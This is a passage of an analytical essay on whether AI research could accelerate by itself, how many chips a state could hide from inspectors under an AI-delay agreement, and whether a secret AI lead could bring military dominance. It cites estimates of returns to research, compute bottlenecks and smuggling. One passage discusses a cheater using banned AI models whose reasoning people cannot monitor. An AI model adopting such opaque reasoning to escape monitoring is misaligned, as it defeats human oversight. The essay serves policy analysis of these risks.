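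When humans do the research, R does not depend on A. A constant staff makes slower and slower progress, and a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI does all the research, a fixed stock of computers can run more AI researchers as software becomes more efficient. R then rises in proportion to A, and with a new constant the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

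Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over all the research takes six months. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. If λ−β is −0.2, each takes about 1.15 times as long, so the second takes 6.9 months and the third 7.9. The table shows the factor by which software efficiency would grow.

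| Time since full automation | λ−β = 0.2 (r above 1) | λ−β = 0 (r = 1) | λ−β = −0.2 (r below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 38 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 years | 1,800 | 64 | 24 |

The three paths barely differ in the first year, so an observer would have trouble telling which one a developer was on. By the third year they differ enormously. The accelerating path cannot continue for long, because the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and computers have limited speed. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

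Suppose two developers automate their research with equal resources, one six months before the other. The second goes through the same stages six months later, so the lead in time stays constant. At first, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's. After 35 months, it is eight times as efficient if λ−β is 0.2, but only 1.5 times as efficient if λ−β is −0.2. Between developers with equal resources, a lead in efficiency therefore grows by itself only if r is above 1.

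Even with r below 1, a covert project would pull ahead of rivals that had stopped improving their software under an agreement. In this example, it would be ahead by a factor of 10 after two years. The value of r would matter more once the rivals found out and resumed their research. With equal resources on both sides, the ratio between them would then shrink if r was below 1 and grow if it was above 1.

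### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing two past growth rates. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while leading companies' research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

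Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including Eth and Davidson's, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on chess programs, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
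| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it, and small differences matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

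That λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, even though researchers normally get in each other's way somewhat. Tadepalli's model, like several others, caps λ at 1. A higher estimate may mean that something besides researchers also contributed to progress.

The obvious candidate is computing power, which grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover. Some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to a developer with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains to one with little. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, better algorithms raised the efficiency of initial training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Dividing these growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for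 staff growth gives an r of about 1.07 at the largest scale and 0.47 at small scale. Neither number describes a developer with a large but fixed stock of computers, such as a covert project that could not add chips. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower in that situation than the historical data suggest.

The estimates have other weaknesses, which do not all bias them in the same direction. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who published papers, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work contributed. Most estimates use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers that a developer can run depends more directly on how efficiently a trained model runs. They also tend to ignore improvements that developers make after the initial training, and including these would raise r. Economists have tested this kind of equation mainly on industries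 that improve by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

In the model above, research needs only AI workers. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a developer with a million AI researchers might leave most of them waiting to use the computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem would be.

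They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. σ is the percentage by which firms increase the computing power they use per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

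A hypothetical example shows how much the value of σ matters. Suppose labor and computing power start out equally important, and a developer multiplies its research labor by 100 without adding computers. If σ is 2, its effective research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effort almost doubles, and even unlimited labor could not more than double it.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion still requires r above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. But then a constant number of human researchers could also set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

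Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations. They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job postings and salary websites. For the price of computing power, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They had no data on how much computing power most companies used for experiments. According to a news report, OpenAI spent one third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

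Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of labor and computing power for the research they want to do. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From these changes, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and computing power strong substitutes.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because small experiments may not reveal what works at full scale. The relevant price is therefore that of one such experiment. If the price of computing power halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on them. When buyers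 spend a larger share on something as its relative price rises, they usually have no good substitute for it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

The two models therefore interpret the same spending in opposite ways. The first has somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed its result, which should not have happened if the model were correct. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing power as training. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the model contains almost no information about what happens when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could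 be badly wrong".

Other evidence casts doubt on the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define research differently, and an error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years. When Whitfill and Wu tested other samples and methods, the gap between the two models persisted, but the first model's estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

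### What the 2026 papers add

The papers of September and October 2026 do not settle the dispute over σ. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might make them better at it. But time may be another bottleneck, they add, because training a leading model can take three months or more. In their example, the third doubling of software efficiency would take only about 2.6 months, so a developer would have to improve its existing models between training runs or make training much faster.

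The larger change is that researchers no longer have to assume full automation. Tadepalli criticizes the older models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading expert at AI research. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share faster and faster, but the tasks left to humans still limit progress. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

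Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table above. When Tadepalli drew random values from the plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

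Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, the true chance is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that for progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Anthropic's leading model of February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic staff came to estimate that AI made them four times as productive, or 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required AI to make them more than nine times as productive.

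On these figures, AI research was not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, but that the gain per point is rising. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the most recent points.

They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost can't fall below $50 million. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. A developer would then have a growing lead in AI research but not necessarily in the abilities that matter to an army or an economy.

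### Evidence from inside AI companies

A compounding advantage would show up as progress that keeps accelerating while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. Leading AI companies have been adding both, so it is hard to tell from their results whether an advantage is compounding.

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The fourfold figure in the calculation above comes from a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, and Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

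Claude has improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, a team of Claude agents designed its own experiments on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer well to full-sized models.

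Claude's judgment about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

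This is strong evidence that AI adds to research effort, and its contribution is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This is weaker evidence of compounding, because a company that becomes four times as productive and stays there makes faster progress, but its progress does not keep accelerating. Anthropic has also found that human review of code has become a bottleneck. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, the work would go ten times faster, but no faster than that until AI took over more of it.

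Part of the growth in AI labor also came from assigning more computers to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI got more research effort by shifting existing resources, and that share cannot keep growing at the same rate.

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers track how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Better models have a lower score on this measure, called log-perplexity or loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

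In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR analysts Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years before.

This is what the start of a software intelligence explosion might look like, but it fits other explanations too. The trend line has bent only once, whereas compounding progress would keep making it steeper, and a few months of data cannot show whether that will happen. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It says OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. In about March 2026, OpenAI released a model that combined two years of accumulated research, mostly by humans, and then used computing power it had been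 unable to use before. If so, the jump was partly a delayed result of earlier work and spending. Pachocki's own forecast fits this explanation fairly well, since it places a possible avalanche of fundamental advances in this kind of training no earlier than 2027.

New methods can also speed up AI progress a lot without much help from AI that does research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Claude was then writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

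Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also provides the best evidence that recent progress came from more than larger training runs. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had estimated. That makes it more plausible that a developer could advance a long way on a fixed stock of chips. But Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure this dependence directly by randomly giving some research teams more labor and others more computing power for experiments.

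## How far could a hidden AI project get?

A covert project would need chips to train models and run experiments, and other countries would try to account for those chips when an agreement began. Its progress would depend on how many chips it could keep hidden and how quickly it could use them to improve its software.

### How many chips a cheater could keep

The most detailed public estimate of how far a hidden project could get comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. It describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

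According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could keep about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project is 80% confident that the share would be between 0.1% and 1.4%. These estimates assume that China cheats competently and starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The author thinks an American covert project could probably keep a similar share, but has looked at that case less closely.

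Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the power of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. Of that total, 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e, 0.5% would be 1 million and 1.4% would be 2.8 million. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total, which is about half of the team's median estimate of 0.5%.

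The estimate is low because most AI chips are easy to track. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most of them are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors could trace many of the rest through manufacturers' sales records. Alexander estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5% of the chips, which is close to the top of the team's range.

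Smuggling provides a rough check on these numbers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power at the time and 3% of the world's.

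Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raises this to a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each probably sold, and gives about 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

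The smuggled share is six times the median share that the Plan A team thinks China could hide. That doesn't necessarily mean the team is too optimistic about inspectors, because smuggling chips into a country is easier than hiding them there from an inspection system. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so buyers had little reason to hide them from their own government. Many orders were for a few hundred or a few thousand chips, while a covert project would have to gather hundreds of thousands. The smuggling also left plenty of evidence, as the indictments show, while the Plan A estimate covers only the chips China could keep without being detected.

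The estimates are close in absolute terms. The 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 0.33% of the scenario's total for 2029, which is well inside the team's range and somewhat more than the covert project in the branch has. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it still had that share when an agreement began, hiding 0.5% of the world total would mean hiding about one in 18 of its own chips. Hiding 1.4% would mean hiding about one in six, which would leave a large discrepancy in China's accounts.

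### A model every six days

By the standards of 2026, 500,000 H100e is ample for training a model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. If the project gets 40% of the chips' maximum speed out of them, which is a realistic figure for a large training run, its total speed is:

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 operations a second

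A training run of 10^26 operations would take 500,000 seconds, or about six days. In the December 2026 post on measuring model capabilities, Kaplan says Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A project with 200,000 H100e, the bottom of the Plan A range, could complete a 10^26-operation run in about two weeks.

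The shortage of chips would limit a covert project's research much more than its final training run. The experiments that show a developer how to do that run can use far more computing power than the run itself. The project could avoid much of this work by copying known methods, but to go beyond them, it would need computing power for its own experiments and for running AI systems that do research.

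In the AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalent chips are used for AI research. The covert project has no customers to serve, so it can use all of its chips for research, but it has only 500,000, about 200 times fewer than the 100 million used for research in the scenario.

### How long it would take to make up the shortfall

Better software can compensate for missing chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that software efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a covert project would make up a 200-fold shortfall in about three years (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). It could then do as much research in a year as all the world's AI developers could when the agreement began.

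A covert project would need much more time at slower rates. The table shows how many years it would need at each rate, including two from the previous section, Tadepalli's 2.5-fold a year and the 1.5-fold a year estimated for small-scale training.

| Hidden computing power | Shortfall in research compute | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 500-fold | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15 |
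| 500,000 H100e | 200-fold | 3.0 | 5.8 | 13 |
| 1 million H100e | 100-fold | 2.6 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 2.8 million H100e | 36-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

The rate of improvement matters more than the number of hidden chips. If both projects improved sixfold a year, one with 2.8 million H100e would be only a year and a half ahead of one with 200,000. If the smaller project improved sixfold a year and the larger only 1.5-fold, the smaller would make up its shortfall more than five years sooner than the larger one.

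Alexander reports that the Plan A team concluded an intelligence explosion in a covert project would be "somewhere north of a decade" away. In the scenario's online discussion, a reader worked out that the covert project seemed to reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why it would need more than ten years when an open race would have needed only about one more year at the time the agreement began. AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

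This reply makes sense only if the project's software improves much more slowly than sixfold a year. Another example in the same discussion suggests what rate the team considers plausible. In that example, governments have dismantled the chip industry under a different agreement, and a covert project with about 100,000 chips improves its algorithms 10-fold to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040. That is 26% to 58% a year, close to the slowest rate in the table.

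There is good reason to expect a rate that low, because the industry made its past gains while its research compute was growing rapidly, and the covert project's would be fixed. In the standard model from the previous section, cutting research effort 200-fold slows progress by a factor of 200^λ. If λ is 0.5, that factor is about 14, and software that would have improved sixfold a year improves by about 14% a year instead. If λ is 1, the improvement starts at less than 1% a year. If r is above 1, the project would then speed up as its software improved, but it would start so slowly that the acceleration might take decades to matter.

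More researchers might help, but only if they can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether they can. A covert project would also have trouble adding researchers. It could recruit only so many people in secret, and its AI researchers would need the same chips as its experiments.

The AI chips would also wear out, after about five years according to a reader of the scenario. If that is right, a project that needs more than a decade would lose most of its original chips before it finished, and would have to replace them while inspectors watched the factories.

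The 200-fold shortfall exaggerates the project's disadvantage because it compares the project with the whole world, whose developers compete, keep many results secret and repeat each other's experiments. If five companies of equal size did all the open research, the covert project would have a fortieth of each company's research compute. At 1.5-fold a year, it would reach a company's starting point in nine years, compared with 13 for the whole world's. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore reasonable for a project that works alone with few chips, but anything that helped the project could bring the time below a decade.

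### Help from leaked algorithms

A hidden project would get its most obvious help from other people's research. Inspectors can count and guard chips but not algorithms, so the project could use any algorithm it learned about. Plan A would still make nearly all AI research public, largely so that outside experts could judge whether new systems were safe.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would reach a covert project under three policies. Under total research transparency, the policy in the scenario, all training code and algorithms are published, but some data and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay secret. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers study the algorithms in isolated facilities and send out only safety information that the parties have agreed to share. Under algorithmic security, these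 facilities are almost completely isolated.

| Policy | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress a covert project could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computing power used for training. A project that steals a trained model gets the benefit of that computing power without owning the chips. Under total research transparency, it would get half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. The author's table describes the first column as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if it is the share that leaks. All the inputs are one person's judgments.

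Leaks on this scale could save a covert project years. Suppose the project can improve its software efficiency 1.5-fold a year on its own, and published research adds a further 1.25-fold. If the two sets of discoveries do not overlap, efficiency grows almost 1.9-fold a year, and the project makes up a 200-fold shortfall in 8.4 years instead of 13. Some discoveries would overlap, so the real saving would be smaller.

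Plan A tries to limit the damage by holding back progress in algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through additional chips, which a covert project cannot copy. But adding chips makes inspection harder. To rule out a hidden stock of 1 million H100e, inspectors have to account for 99.5% of the world's chips if the total is 200 million H100e, and 99.95% if it grows to 2 billion.

Leaked algorithms do less to improve the covert project's position relative to its rivals, because the rivals have the same algorithms and far more chips. Astral Codex Ten says that under Plan A, licensed companies would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pause. By the reader's calculation, the covert project would reach that level in about 2043. It would spend most of its existence building what its rivals already had, and would gain a lead only if it passed the agreed ceiling before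 its rivals raised it.

Stolen weights could advance a hidden project much more suddenly than leaked algorithms. A project that copied a model as good as the best human researchers could put it to work on AI research the same day, instead of spending years building one. In the table, a 10% leak of weights gives a tenth of the benefit, but a thief either has a working model or does not. A one-in-ten chance that the best model is stolen is probably more dangerous than a certain leak of a tenth of all progress.

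### Algorithms that the agreement bans

A covert project could also use methods that everyone else had given up. AI models today do much of their reasoning in readable text, which lets people monitor them. Models that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient, but people could not follow what they were doing. The parties to an agreement could ban such models and use more chips to get the same results safely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this need for extra chips a safety tax.

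A cheater using the banned methods would avoid the extra computing that safe methods need. If the safe methods needed ten times as much computing power as the banned ones, a project with 1/200 of its rivals' research compute could achieve as much as they would with 1/20 of theirs. At an improvement of 1.5-fold a year, closing a 20-fold gap takes 7.4 years.

One reader asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering algorithms that the rest of the world had banned. The authors' general answer to worries about algorithms is to restrict progress in algorithms but allow it in chips, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not. This would leave fewer forbidden discoveries to copy, but the project could still make its own. Repeating a discovery is also easier than making it the first time, because the project already knows that the method works. Its main obstacle would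 be a shortage of chips, as in the rest of its research.

Some critics fear a much larger breakthrough. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that researchers would probably find a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Counting chips would then achieve very little. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that if such an algorithm appeared, both governments would know about it, and either could run it secretly.

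This is more likely if important discoveries don't need large experiments. A third participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and so doubted that a small group could find a new approach and reach superintelligence without huge amounts of computing power. If that estimate is right, the shortage of chips protects against breakthroughs as well as ordinary progress. One of the plan's authors was open to tighter restrictions on research if enough political support appeared, but thought they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI.

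Even without a breakthrough, a secret project gets easier to hide over time. Alexander points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI that takes a giant data center to train today may eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Anyone could then hide enough chips. Alexander expects this to take decades, and gives it as one reason an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

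### Why the start date matters

All of these estimates depend on how much research remains when the agreement begins. In the scenario, an open race is then about a year from superintelligence. Suppose that this last year would take 100 million H100e working on research throughout, with no further gains in efficiency. The covert project has to do the same amount of work, but it does not have to wait until it has made up its whole shortfall, because it makes some progress every year. If it has 500,000 H100e and its efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the work it has done after T years, measured in millions of H100e-years, is:

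0.5 × (1.5^T − 1) / ln 1.5

This reaches 100 after about 11 years, which is close to the Plan A team's result. The covert project would need 7.5 years if the agreement began when the open race had three months to go, and about five if it began with one month to go. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, these three times would fall to 3.3, 2.5 and 1.9 years. A later start shortens the project by about 3.5 to 6 years at the slower rate, but only by about a year at the faster one.

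The calculation leaves out another advantage of a late start. Before AI can do AI research, a covert project needs a large staff of experts, who are scarce and may reveal the project. Once the research is largely automated, the project needs a copy of a good model and enough chips to run it. Its progress could then accelerate by itself if r is above 1. In that case, the 11-year figure would be too long, because it assumes a steady rate of progress.

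Delay also lets a cheater hide more chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that world computing power was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. In the scenario, it reaches 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly doubling each year. If a cheater can always hide 0.5% of the total, each year of delay roughly doubles the number of chips it can hide.

The scenario's agreement takes effect about a year before AI could do all of an AI company's programming. One author thinks the risk from covert projects looks manageable with that start and would be lower with an earlier one. The risk would be much more serious, in this author's view, if the agreement began deep into an intelligence explosion. The same author expects governments to become more willing to act as the effects of AI grow, so an agreement may be easiest to reach when cheating on it is most dangerous.

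Little time may be left for an early start. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, but assuming that several years remain would be unsafe.

A country that is behind when the talks begin might also insist on catching up first. One reader of the scenario doubted that China would accept an agreement that froze its models a year behind America's. If the agreement let China catch up openly, any covert Chinese project could start from that higher level too. Total research transparency would give China the algorithms it needed to catch up.

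### The authors' odds

In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the team thinks the project has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, because it would have to avoid discovery and progress fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain whatever happened to its covert project. But the agreement would slow America whether or not China cheated. The covert project would add to that gain only if it produced something useful, and it would put the agreement at risk in the meantime.

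*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to react, at around 20% in the first ten years. It also says that the chance of either country attempting a significant project may be low. If that chance were 50%, a 20% overall risk would mean that an attempt worked, or forced a reaction, 40% of the time. This is higher than the 10% figure partly because forcing a reaction is easier than winning. The branch also describes a project with half the median number of chips, so its odds are a poor guide to how a cheater with more chips would do.

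The team does not claim much precision. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they list the subject among those that most need further research. The member who raised the case of a 100,000-chip project in a world without a chip industry wrote that it was not obvious how it would go. Better estimates of the number of hidden chips would help less than knowing how fast a developer can improve its software without adding hardware. AI companies could find out by running the randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose.

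## Could a secret AI lead be turned into military superiority?

A state that secretly built an advanced AI model would still have the same army, ships and missiles as before. To gain militarily from cheating, it would have to use the model to attack its rivals' computers, design new weapons or direct its forces better, and do so before the rivals caught up.

The largest possible gain is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a state with such a lead could be sure of defeating any rival and still lose some of its own cities to the rival's last few nuclear missiles. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that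 a state could use with almost no harm to itself.

### The case that a short lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case that an AI lead could become military superiority in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

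Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage an AI lead could bring to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought even a few months' lead might be enough if it produced superhuman hacking, drones that could kill a rival's leaders, or new biological weapons. He also thought arms control would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

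Delaney lists reasons why a small initial lead could widen. Besides automating its research, the leader could use its better AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects while it built up its economy and armed forces. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, though that expectation could be wrong. Delaney also stresses that the size of the lead matters, so reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy.

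The Gulf War comparison omits that coalition forces had owned stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better tank sights for years, and had trained with them. A covert project would have designs but no equipment. It would also have far fewer AI scientists than Aschenbrenner imagined. In the Plan A scenario, China's covert project has 0.25% of the world's AI computing power. If all the world's chips could run a billion AI scientists, the project could run 2.5 million, and any that worked on weapons could not also work on improving the AI.

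Aschenbrenner also assumes that progress continues all the way to superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider the possibility that AI will instead be "bounded and jagged" in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by the website Kritik Bakış. In that case, progress would hit limits, at least for a while, and a system might be superb at mathematics or programming but still be poor at judgment, creativity or some physical tasks. Sullivan and Feldman do not predict which will happen. They argue that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence, but that otherwise countries should care more about putting AI to use than about being first.

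Evidence from 2026 so far supports "jagged" better than "bounded". METR's analysts found a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining loss, which is evidence against a limit. But Anthropic's models were still much better at experiments with a fixed goal than at improving on a researcher's good judgment. A jagged lead would help a cheater most with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into networks. If progress did reach a limit not far above an agreement's ceiling, a covert project would gain little by passing that ceiling.

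### From a working model to a fielded force

Using a secret model for cyber attacks takes little besides software. Using it to develop new weapons takes testing and factories as well as designs, and using it to improve command takes data, training and officers willing to rely on it.

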